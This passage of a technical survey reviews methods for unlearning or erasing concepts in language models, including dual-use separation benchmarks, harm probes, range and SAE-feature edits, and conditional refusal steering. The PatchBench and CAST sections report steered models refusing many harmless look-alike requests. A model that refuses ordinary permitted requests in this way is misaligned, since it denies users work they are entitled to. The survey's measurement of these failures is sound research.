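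Kale and Harris trained four models on both halves of the pairs, then used four methods to unlearn the harmful half while continuing to train on the harmless half. Two of the methods, RMU and gradient ascent (essentially GradDiff), also appeared in the Challenger tests. The other two were SimNPO, a simpler relative of NPO, and UNDIAL, which trains a model to imitate its own predictions with the unwanted tokens made less likely.

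Their main measure is *contextual separation*. For a concept c, it is

separation(c) = helpfulness on harmless questions about c − harmfulness on harmful questions about c

Another model, GPT-5.4, scores both from 0 to 1, and the overall figure weights each concept by its number of questions. A model gets 0 whether it writes nonsense in response to everything (0 − 0) or fully answers everything, harmful or not (1 − 1).

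The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Model | Harmfulness | Helpfulness | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Trained on both halves | 0.65 | 0.59 | −0.06 |
| Then gradient ascent | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Then SimNPO | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| Then UNDIAL | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Then RMU | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Trained only on the harmless half | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

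Gradient ascent undid the harmful training, but it left the model less helpful than before that training. RMU did best of the four methods, but its separation was only half that of the model trained on harmless data alone. About half of that gap came from lower helpfulness and about half from higher harmfulness. The comparison is demanding because the model trained on harmless data never saw the harmful answers, but it shows that much greater separation is possible.

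A simpler approach also beat all four methods. Kale and Harris trained the original model on the harmless half plus the harmful prompts paired with short refusals, which gave a separation of 0.43. They caution that this tests the model's behaviour, not whether it has lost the knowledge. The same caution applies to the whole benchmark, since the original Llama may have known much of the harmful material before the experiment began.

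In the Qwen 2.5 family, separation after RMU rose with model size, from 0.26 to 0.37 to 0.53. The original models' scores also rose, from 0.22 to 0.27 to 0.38, so only part of the improvement came from better unlearning.

Kale and Harris conclude that separation depends more on the concept and the model than on the method. In the smallest Qwen model, anonymity and social media were among the three best-separated concepts with every method, and robotics and surveillance were among the three worst. In Llama, encryption was among the best with every method and automation was among the worst, but in Qwen automation was among the best with three of the four methods. Both models were given the same questions, so the difficulty of the questions can't explain this reversal. Chemical synthesis was among the three worst with two methods in Llama and one in Qwen.

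The conclusion holds better for which concepts separate well than for how well they separate overall. In the smallest Qwen model, overall separation ranged from 0.01 with gradient ascent to 0.26 with RMU, so the choice of method still mattered a lot.

The scores may also be too high. GPT-3.5 wrote the harmful answers and GPT-5 wrote the harmless ones, so a method could separate them partly by writing style. Many of the harmless examples are about defence or education, which makes their purpose easier to recognise than that of a bare technical question.

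### Shielding the harmless directions

Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, tries to protect harmless uses by limiting what an edit can respond to. A layer multiplies an incoming activation h by a weight matrix W. Unlearning adds a change D to the weights, so the output becomes Wh + Dh. Ronchetti runs harmless questions through the model, finds the principal directions of their activations, and collects these as the columns of a matrix V. The output then becomes

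Wh + D(I − VVᵀ)h

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. The bracket is directional removal applied only to the input of the edit. If h lies entirely along the harmless directions, the bracket turns it into zero and the output is still Wh.

In the made-up example, if the lesson S is protected, the edit's only input from the plot is H. When H is present, the edit can subtract the layer's output for S, which removes the chemistry from the plot and leaves it in the lesson. But this works only if H is large enough. If the plot's activation lies almost entirely along the protected directions, the edit has to amplify a small remainder, which is the problem with overlap described earlier.

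Ronchetti edited the attention outputs in the last quarter of each model's layers. With 100 harmless questions, the directions that accounted for 95% of these outputs' squared length took up only 8% of the dimensions. But the share of protected dimensions grows with the number of questions. In the residual stream, it rose from 4% with ten questions to 27% with 500.

The main version, Projected LoRA, trains a small set of added weights to make passages about hacking less likely. The table shows the percentage of harmful ConceptGuard questions each model answered and its accuracy on two multiple-choice tests, one of hazardous cybersecurity knowledge and one of general knowledge. Random guessing would score 25% on the cybersecurity test.

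| Model | Harmful questions answered | Cybersecurity test | General test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 22.5 → 3.9 | 49.3 → 48.0 | 73.9 → 72.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 30.6 → 23.3 | 41.1 → 40.6 | 57.1 → 56.3 |
| Granite-4.2-3B | 78.0 → 66.9 | 38.4 → 28.1 | 52.4 → 32.3 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 98.8 → 99.6 | 42.7 → 42.1 | 58.0 → 58.2 |

All four models still answered over 99% of the harmless questions. Qwen refused far more of the harmful ones after the edit, yet it kept nearly all its hazardous knowledge. Granite's score for hazardous knowledge fell most of the way to the level of guessing, but its general score also fell by 20 points. SmolLM3 almost never refused before or after the edit. Ronchetti concludes that the method mainly steers models toward refusals they already tended to give, and does not erase the facts.

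A second version needs no training. It finds the principal directions of activations for hazardous text and deletes the layer's response to them, except for any part that lies along the harmless directions. This version is closer to directional removal, and it worked less well. Gemma answered 41% of the harmful questions after this edit, compared with 31% after the first.

It is also unclear how much the shield contributed. Ronchetti trained Qwen with and without it and reports no change in how often either version answered harmless questions. The test only checks whether the model answers instead of refusing, so it would miss a decline in the quality of the answers. Ronchetti did not compare the method with others such as RMU.

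Ronchetti also suggests that harmful and harmless purposes diverge mostly in late layers, because harmless activations occupy fewer dimensions there. But the number of dimensions doesn't show how far harmless activations are from harmful ones.

### Predicting the damage

If separation varies this much, it would help to know before an edit which harmless knowledge is at risk. Su, Shah and Le (2026) built a predictor for this in *PREUNLEARN*. They made 100 sets of 50 Wikipedia passages, drawn from ten topics, and used three methods to make two models unlearn each set separately. They measured damage as the ratio of a model's perplexity after unlearning to its perplexity before.

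Using gradient ascent to make Llama 3.1 8B forget certain passages also made the model worse on other passages, somewhat more so when they shared the same topic. Perplexity rose on average to 5.2 times its original value for the passages to forget, 3.8 times for other passages on the same topic, and 2.4 times for passages on other topics. Accuracy on questions about these three groups fell by 9.3, 3.6 and 2.9 percentage points.

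The predictor estimates a leakage ratio for each pair of texts, one to forget and one to keep:

leakage = log(perplexity increase on the text to keep) / log(perplexity increase on the text to forget)

A ratio of 0 means that only the target text was damaged, and 1 means that both texts were damaged equally. The average increases above would give ratios of about 0.8 for text on the same topic and 0.5 for text on other topics.

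The predictor's most useful input was the distance between the two texts' average embeddings, which a separate model computed before any unlearning. When Su and colleagues tested the predictor in Llama on topics it hadn't trained on, its ranking of the damage correlated with the actual ranking at 0.54 to 0.59, depending on the unlearning method. A version that used only the relation between the average embeddings scored 0.35 to 0.60. Elsewhere the paper gives correlations as high as 0.93 for a similar test, so the predictor's accuracy is uncertain.

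The predictor would probably be of limited help with dual-use concepts. Lessons about chemical synthesis and harmful plots involving it are likely to have similar embeddings, so the predictor would rate the lessons as being at high risk. That rating would be a reason to add lessons to the data the model should keep, but it wouldn't show whether anything in the model separates the two purposes.

### Is harmful purpose readable?

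Researchers disagree about whether H exists. Some think harmful use has its own representation, which a method can read and target. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, report a direction for harmfulness distinct from the one for refusal. They read harmfulness at the last token of the user's instruction and refusal at a later token, just before the reply.

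The other position is that harmfulness is a judgement about the whole situation, including who is asking and why, and so doesn't belong to the representation of any concept. Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, writes the label as

H = h(T, I, C)

In this formula, H is the label "harmful" or "harmless", T is the text, I is the person's intent, and C is the context, such as their role and whether they have permission. Someone analysing a malicious program to defend a company can use the same technical vocabulary as someone adapting it for an attack, but the two uses should get opposite labels.

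The best results for the first position look almost perfect. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fitted linear probes to eight chat models, then applied them unchanged to 138 further-trained versions of those models. At the last token of the request, the probes' AUROC was at least 0.9987 in every version, including those that complied with most harmful requests.

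But the harmful and harmless requests came from different collections, which also differ in style. On requests from new collections, the AUROC in the original models fell to 0.83–0.96. It was 0.67–0.93 when the harmless requests sounded harmful. At their original cutoff, the probes caught only 27–51% of the new harmful requests.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, found a similar drop and traced part of it to phrasing. They replaced the harmful content of requests but kept the sentence structure, for example changing "How to make a bomb" to "How to make a bread". Their probes correctly classified only 8–37% of the altered requests as harmless. When they reworded the same harmless content, accuracy rose to 83–100%.

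Some probes rely less on wording. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on XSTest's safe questions and their harmful counterparts, which use the same alarming words. The probes' AUROC on types of question left out of training was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than a text-only classifier's. But on another benchmark, they wrongly flagged 29–42% of harmless prompts that sound harmful.

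XSTest is partly a test of ambiguous words. Schwarz tested dual use more directly, with 70 pairs of harmful and harmless requests that have the same topic and a similar form. Difference-of-means probes trained on ordinary harmful and harmless requests had an AUROC of at least 0.996 on requests of that kind, but only 0.70–0.86 on the matched pairs across five models. The harmful request usually still scored higher than its partner, but no single cutoff worked well for all the pairs. With the original cutoff, the probes caught 94–100% of the harmful requests but also blocked 69–99% of the harmless ones.

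The same probes blocked at most 1.2% of XSTest's safe questions. This supports the idea that dual use is harder than polysemy, though only a tenth of those questions depend on homonyms. But Wang and colleagues' probes wrongly flagged 40–80% of the safe questions, so success on XSTest depends on which probe is used.

Schwarz got much better results by training new probes on matched pairs for three of the models, with an AUROC of at least 0.98 on pairs left out of training. The models therefore represent the difference between the requests in a form that probes can read. However, a classifier trained on word counts from the same pairs scored 0.955, so most of the difference was already visible in the wording.

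Even a perfect H might not be a single direction. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained separate probes for 55 kinds of harm, such as employment scams and weapons. The resulting directions lay in a subspace with far fewer than 55 dimensions, but more than one.

The evidence indicates that a probe can separate harmful from harmless uses of the same meaning when the request expresses its purpose and the probe has learned from matched examples. It can't do so when the text doesn't reveal the purpose. If a teacher and a poisoner type exactly the same question into the same model, with no preceding text, the activations are identical and no direction can separate them. Schwarz recommends getting evidence of a person's role and permission from outside the probe, for example through authenticated accounts.

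## Can smaller units or context-dependent edits spare the other meanings?

Directional removal subtracts along the same line in every activation, whatever the word means in that context. To limit damage to other meanings, researchers have tried editing single neurons or learned features, fitting a larger subspace, editing only in certain contexts, and training the model so that its concepts are easier to separate. They have mostly tested these methods on topics such as sport and business rather than on homonyms, so any estimate of how well they would separate two senses of "bank" is partly a guess.

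### Editing part of a neuron's range

Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, call each entry of an activation a neuron, rather than only the units inside an MLP. They recorded each entry's values for texts on different topics. An entry's values for one topic followed a roughly bell-shaped curve, and the curves for different topics often had different centres. Their method, NeuronLens, changes an entry only when its value lies in the range that is typical of the unwanted topic:

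μ − 2.5σ to μ + 2.5σ

μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the entry's values for that topic. The method sets the entry to zero if its value is inside the range and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

Suppose an entry's values for lending and for riversides have the same spread. If their averages are four standard deviations apart, the lending range covers 99% of the lending values and only 7% of the riverside values. If the averages are one standard deviation apart, the range covers 93% of the riverside values, so the method is hardly better than always zeroing the entry.

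Haider and colleagues found considerable overlap between topics in some of their measurements, although they describe the overlap as limited. In Llama 3.2 3B, with four news topics, two topics overlapped by more than half in 56% of the comparisons.

The main test edited the 30% of entries with the largest average values for a topic, in the second-to-last layer. Always zeroing those entries lowered Llama's accuracy on the target topic by 93 points and on the other three topics by 66. Zeroing them only within the range had about the same effect on the target topic but reduced the loss on the others to 48 points. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 7.0 to 8.0 with the range and to 12.8 without it. The range helped, but an edit that lowers accuracy on other topics by 48 points is still not precise. In GPT-2, which the researchers had trained for the task, using the range reduced the loss on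 the other topics from 16 points to 6.

They also tried to stop Llama from predicting particular words. Zeroing the entries linked to "they" lowered accuracy by 50 points on "they" and 40 points on other pronouns. With ranges, accuracy fell by 61 points on "they" and 9 points on other pronouns. But this experiment separates one word form from another, and doesn't test whether two meanings of the same form can be separated.

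Directional removal appears to do far more unintended damage than a range edit. When Haider and colleagues projected a topic's direction out of layer 14 of Llama, accuracy on that topic fell from 100% to zero, accuracy on the other three topics fell by 92 to 100 points, and perplexity rose by about 900 to 1,070. A range edit lowered accuracy by 89 to 98 points on the target topic and by 19 to 39 points on the others, and it raised perplexity by less than one.

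The edits did almost the same damage with all four directions, so they probably deleted something the directions had in common. When the researchers steered against a difference of means instead, perplexity rose by only two to six, so this much damage is not a normal result of removing a topic.

One possible explanation is a large constant component. Suppose most text scores about 50 along v and text about sport scores 52. Projection then removes the full score of about 50 from every activation, though only the difference of 2 relates to sport. LEACE avoids this by measuring each activation relative to the average. The experiment shows that a plain projection at one layer can badly damage a model, but it is weaker evidence that ranges work better than a well-fitted direction.

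### Suppressing sparse autoencoder features

Individual entries of an activation may be poor units because a model's concepts need not line up with them. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025) compared these entries with SAE features in Gemma 2 2B in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*. For each of four parts of speech, they listed the 80 entries or features with the highest average activity. About 38% of the listed entries were common to all four parts of speech, compared with about 18% of the listed features for an SAE with about 16,000 features. The share was lower still for an SAE with 65,000.

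They also introduced a gentler edit, called Attenuation via Posterior Probabilities (APP). For each unit, it estimates the probability that the current value came from the unwanted concept, and shrinks the value accordingly:

new value = (1 − probability of the concept, given the value) × old value

If a value is four times as common in text about lending as in text about riversides, the probability is 80%, so the method keeps 20% of the value. Like NeuronLens, it does not change values outside the concept's usual range.

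The researchers scored each edit by the drop in accuracy on the target concept minus the average drop on the others. For news topics, APP scored 0.35 on the model's own entries and 0.60 on features from a 65,000-feature SAE. For types of named entity, such as people and places, it scored 0.08 and 0.51. APP did better on SAE features than on entries in 38 of 40 comparisons. But better units alone were not enough, since completely zeroing SAE features beat completely zeroing entries in only 19 of 40.

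These scores can hide a lot of damage. An edit that lowers the target by 100 points and everything else by 40 scores 0.60, the same as one that lowers the target by 60 and leaves everything else unchanged. APP also treats all the listed concepts as equally common. If riversides were nine times as common as lending, the value in the example would come from lending only 31% of the time, but the method would still remove four-fifths of it.

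SAEs may also split one meaning among many features. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, therefore edit groups of features that activate together across layers. When they asked Gemma 2 2B for the capital of China, it gave "Beijing" a probability of 97%. After they switched off the group for China, the top answer was "Madrid", followed by "Warsaw" and "Rome". The edit removed the country but left the idea of a capital city. Switching off a group often, though not always, preserved the model's performance on other tasks.

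Some groups contained features whose automatic descriptions didn't fit. The groups for "beautiful", for example, included features described as about Scotland. Deng and colleagues take this as a sign that SAE features still mix concepts, although the descriptions might just be wrong. PS-Eval provides more direct evidence of mixing for word senses, since an SAE's strongest feature often stayed the same when a word's meaning changed.

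### Editing the weights

*Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues, 2025) introduces PISCES, which changes the model's weights, whereas the methods so far change activations while the model runs. PISCES edits the fixed vectors that MLP neurons add to the residual stream. An SAE splits each vector into features. PISCES selects features that promote words related to the unwanted concept, and the researchers check the selection by hand. The method then sets those features to negative values and rebuilds the neuron's vector from the result.

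PISCES has an advantage over projection when meanings share a direction. Suppose one neuron fires for money and adds F, the finance direction, while another fires for an unrelated reason and adds a vector that partly overlaps with F. Projection removes the F component from both. PISCES can edit only the first neuron, so text that doesn't make that neuron fire is unaffected. This is similar to editing only sense-selective neurons, except that PISCES can also remove F from what a neuron adds and keep the rest.

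Gur-Arieh and colleagues removed eleven concepts, including Harry Potter, golf and uranium, from two models. They tested for damage to similar topics, for example by asking about *The Lord of the Rings* after removing Harry Potter. They also retrained each edited model on text about the removed concept that didn't contain the answers to the test questions, to see whether the answers came back, which would mean the edit had only hidden them. The table compares PISCES with RMU and with ELM, which trains a small set of added weights. All scores are percentages of the original model's accuracy.

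| Model and method | Removed concept | Similar topics | Removed concept after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, ELM | 15.0 | 53.9 | 85.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B, RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 | 79.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B, PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 51.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ELM | 21.2 | 71.1 | 103.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, RMU | 8.3 | 86.7 | 93.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, PISCES | 7.7 | 87.6 | 65.4 |

PISCES did best on every measure, but in Llama its lead over RMU on similar topics was under one point, well within the margin of error. Its clearest advantage was that less of the removed knowledge came back after retraining. The similar topics test only for neighbour damage. One could test for same-word damage by removing the concept of golf and then asking about the Volkswagen Golf.

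The method depends on the SAE having learned the right features. It worked well for golf and baseball, which had clear features of their own, and less well for uranium, which didn't. Removing more features was associated with lower scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, probably because each rebuilt vector contains a small error.

Ambiguous words add another risk because PISCES identifies features by the words they promote. A feature that promotes "loan", "deposit" and "mortgage" is clearly about lending. But one that promotes only "bank", "Bank" and "banks" would look like a finance feature to someone looking for one, even if the model also used it for riverbanks.

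### Removing more than a line

If a concept isn't confined to one direction, one option is to remove more directions. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) introduces LEOPARD, which learns a projection that makes the whole distribution of representations the same with and without the concept. This is a stronger goal than LEACE's, which only makes the averages the same.

To compare two distributions, LEOPARD first needs a similarity between points. It uses

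k(x, y) = exp(−distance² / 2σ²)

which is 1 for identical points and approaches 0 for distant ones. The constant σ sets how quickly it falls. The gap between groups A and B is then

average k within A + average k within B − 2 × average k between A and B

The gap is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

This can detect a concept that LEACE leaves unchanged, such as the earlier example that adds v in half its contexts and −v in the other half. Along v, activations with the concept are at 1 or −1, and activations without it are at 0. With σ = 1, the average similarity is about 0.57 within the first group, 1 within the second and 0.61 between them, so the gap is 0.57 + 1 − 2 × 0.61, or about 0.35. Removing v puts every activation at 0 along that line, which reduces the gap to 0.

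LEOPARD uses gradual training to search for a projection with a small gap, and a person chooses in advance how many dimensions the projection keeps. A second version first applies a LEACE-style projection so that the averages match. Saillenfest and Lemberger tested the method by removing gender from word vectors and biographies, and dialect from tweets. They report that it erased these concepts better than earlier nonlinear methods on many of the tests, but that classifiers trained on the edited representations performed moderately worse.

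Keeping fewer dimensions makes the concept harder to recover but also leaves less of everything else. Removing one of 300 dimensions takes away, on average, a third of 1% of a random unit vector's squared length, and removing 150 takes away half of its squared length. Meanings related to the concept will usually lose more. Saillenfest and Lemberger say that no single number of dimensions is best for every purpose.

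They also argue that an orthogonal projection preserves the distances between representations. This is true only when the difference between two representations lies entirely within the subspace that the projection keeps.

LEOPARD still applies the same projection in every context, and unlike SPLINCE, it doesn't take a list of concepts to protect. Making distributions match is also a strict requirement for a topic. In the earlier example of "bank" in news and travel writing, it would delete much of the difference between the two genres. The method may suit a broad attribute such as gender better than one sense of a word.

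### Editing only when a detector fires

A more direct way to spare the harmless uses is to leave them unedited. *Conditional activation steering* (CAST) does this with two vectors. The *behaviour vector* changes the output, and the *condition vector* marks the contexts in which to use it. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) describes CAST as computing the cosine between the current activation and the condition vector, and adding the behaviour vector only if the cosine is above a threshold.

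The same gate could control a removal. The edited activation would be

x − g(v·x)v

where g is 1 if the detector fires and 0 if it doesn't. Detection and removal can then use different directions, and even different layers. This is useful because, as the work on causal probes also suggests, the best direction for reading a concept may be a poor one for changing what the model writes.

Sometimes the sign of v·x is enough to decide whether to edit. *Don't Lose Focus* mentions a steering method that acts only when an activation already points toward the target direction. The same rule for removal would fix an earlier example, in which a lender's bank was (1, 0, 1), a river bank was (0, 1, 1), and removing the difference between them sent both to (0.5, 0.5, 1). If we subtract the river bank from the lender's bank to get that difference, the lender's bank has a positive component along it and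 the river bank has a negative one. If removal acts only on positive components, the lender's bank still moves to (0.5, 0.5, 1) but the river bank stays at (0, 1, 1).

*Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024) introduced CAST, which checks its condition only once, while the model reads the prompt. If the condition is met, CAST applies the edit to every token of the reply. This avoids the problem with "the bank by the river" when the words that settle the sense are in the prompt, because the check comes after them. But a prompt about bank loans would switch the edit on for the whole reply, including a remark that the house stands on a river bank.

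The paper also warns that results depend heavily on the threshold and other settings. *C-ΔΘ* (2026), which uses CAST as a baseline, tries many combinations of threshold and detector layer and keeps the one with the highest F1 score for telling harmful prompts from harmless ones.

That score depends on how common harmful prompts are. Suppose 1% of a word's 10,000 uses are harmful, and a detector catches 95% of the harmful uses but wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones.

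| | Edited | Left alone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmful uses** | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| **Harmless uses** | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |

Of the 590 edits, 84% fall on harmless text, but the detector still leaves 95% of the harmless uses unedited. Removal without a detector would have edited all 9,900. Reporting only one of these percentages can make the detector look useless or excellent. To bring harmless text down to half of the edits, the detector could misfire on no more than about 1% of harmless uses.

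If harmful and harmless uses had been equally common, only 5% of the edits would have been to harmless text, and the detector's F1 score would have been 0.95 instead of 0.28. A threshold chosen on a balanced set of prompts may therefore be much too low for ordinary use.

*PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such gates misfire in difficult cases. The researchers collected harmful requests that particular models had answered, and steered the models toward refusal. For each request they wrote harmful variants and ten harmless look-alikes, five that reused its main harmful words and five that copied its structure. Before steering, the models refused 18–40% of the harmful requests and answered 97–99% of the look-alikes. The table shows these percentages after steering, which was either always on or gated by CAST.

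| Model | Harmful refused, always on | Harmful refused, gated | Harmless answered, always on | Harmless answered, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 95.6 | 82.5 | 66.8 | 82.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 89.9 | 67.5 | 63.2 | 91.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88.4 | 81.5 | 47.8 | 70.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 87.1 | 58.5 | 28.4 | 76.8 |

The gate helped in all four models, though it missed some harmful requests. The gated Llama still refused 29% of the harmless look-alikes. Its MMLU score fell by only 0.07 points, because MMLU questions seldom resemble harmful requests and so rarely set off the gate. In Gemma, the gate misfired mostly on look-alikes that shared words with harmful requests, and in Llama mostly on those that shared their structure. For an ambiguous word, the look-alikes are a better guide than MMLU, because every harmless use contains the word.

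Another method, AlphaSteer, varies the strength of steering for each input and is designed to leave harmless inputs alone. With AlphaSteer, Gemma answered 95% of the look-alikes, many more than with CAST, but its MMLU score fell by 10 points, compared with half a point with CAST. A method can therefore do well on one test and badly on the other. In these experiments, steering adds refusals rather than removing concepts. The look-alike tests count only refusals, so they may miss answers that got worse.

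A gate can be only as good as its detector, which has to solve the original problem of telling the uses apart. *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2025) is an extreme case. It aims to make models judge whether an argument is logically valid, regardless of how plausible it sounds. The detector estimates from the activations whether the argument is valid, which is the same question the model has to answer, and the estimate determines which way to steer. Two detectors, CAST and a variant called K-CAST, worked about equally well in a small Qwen model, but K-CAST was much better in a small Llama model.

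A detector could probably distinguish two senses of "bank", since context usually shows which one is meant. Dual-use concepts are harder. The lowest rate at which Schwarz's original probes misfired on matched requests was 69%, and at that rate a gate would edit 6,831 of the 9,900 harmless uses in the example.

Gating also doesn't improve the edit itself. Haider and colleagues steered each entry of an activation only when its value was in the unwanted topic's range. Perplexity then rose by one to two instead of two to six, but the damage to the other news topics shrank for two of the four target topics and grew for the other two.

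### Separating meanings during training

All these repairs start from a finished model, whose concepts may overlap in inconvenient ways. The alternative is to design the model so that they don't. An early attempt is *Backpack Language Models* (2023), in which every word has several fixed vectors, called sense vectors, instead of one. *Character-level Chinese Backpack Language Models* (2023), which applies the design to Chinese characters, gives the model's representation of a text as

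o = sum of α × C, over every sense vector C of every word so far

The weights α are never negative, and a separate part of the model computes them from the context. The model then scores each possible next word by taking the dot product of o with that word's embedding.

This resembles the weighted sum of senses in older word vectors, except that the weights change with the sentence. Ideally, "bank" would have one vector for lenders and another for riversides, with weights of perhaps 0.1 and 0.9 in "the muddy bank". Deleting the lender vector would then change very little in that sentence. It would also leave the vectors for "loan" unchanged, which is useful for editing a single word, but deleting finance would require editing every financial word in the vocabulary. The part that computes the weights might also continue to use the deleted meaning.

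The model learned its vectors without labels for word senses, and they came to reflect different ways a word helps to predict others rather than dividing neatly by sense. One vector captured general relatedness for almost every word, and another captured which words tend to come next. The relatedness vector for "bank" could therefore reflect both lenders and riversides.

Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, instead decide before training where a particular concept will go. They trained small autoencoders to compress and reconstruct colours, using four or five numbers for each colour. About 83 of the 96,064 training examples had the label "red". For these, the training loss included the term

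1 − z·v

where z is the compressed colour, scaled to length one, and v is the direction reserved for red. The term is smallest when red lies exactly along v. Another term kept different colours from crowding together.

Projecting v out at run time raised the average squared error for red from 0 to 0.28, about the error expected if the model replaced red with grey. The error for the six other colours tested, including lime and cyan, didn't change. Permanently deleting the weights for that dimension instead raised the error by 0.33 for red and 0.34 for cyan. The model had apparently stored cyan, the opposite of red, at the other end of the same line, as in the autoencoders with two features in opposite directions.

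The projection spared cyan, which is odd. The paper's formula is ordinary directional removal, which deletes a component whatever its sign, so it should have damaged both red and cyan. The result would make sense if the edit, like the sign rule above, acted only on colours on red's side of the line.

To make permanent deletion precise, Fraser and Wielopolski trained further models with an extra term that pushed all colours away from the reserved dimension, while the labelled examples pulled red toward it. Deleting the dimension then raised the error for red by 0.34 and left the error for cyan unchanged, which suggests that keeping other concepts out of the dimension was as important as putting red in it. These figures come from the most selective of the best models in each set of 60, so a typical model would probably do somewhat worse.

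No one seems to have tried this in a language model. Colours leave out the main difficulty, because red means the same thing in every example, whereas the meaning of "bank" depends on context. The labels would have to mark the lending sense rather than the word form, as with the examples used to fit a direction. The developer would also have to choose the concepts before training, when it may not be clear which ones anyone will want to remove.
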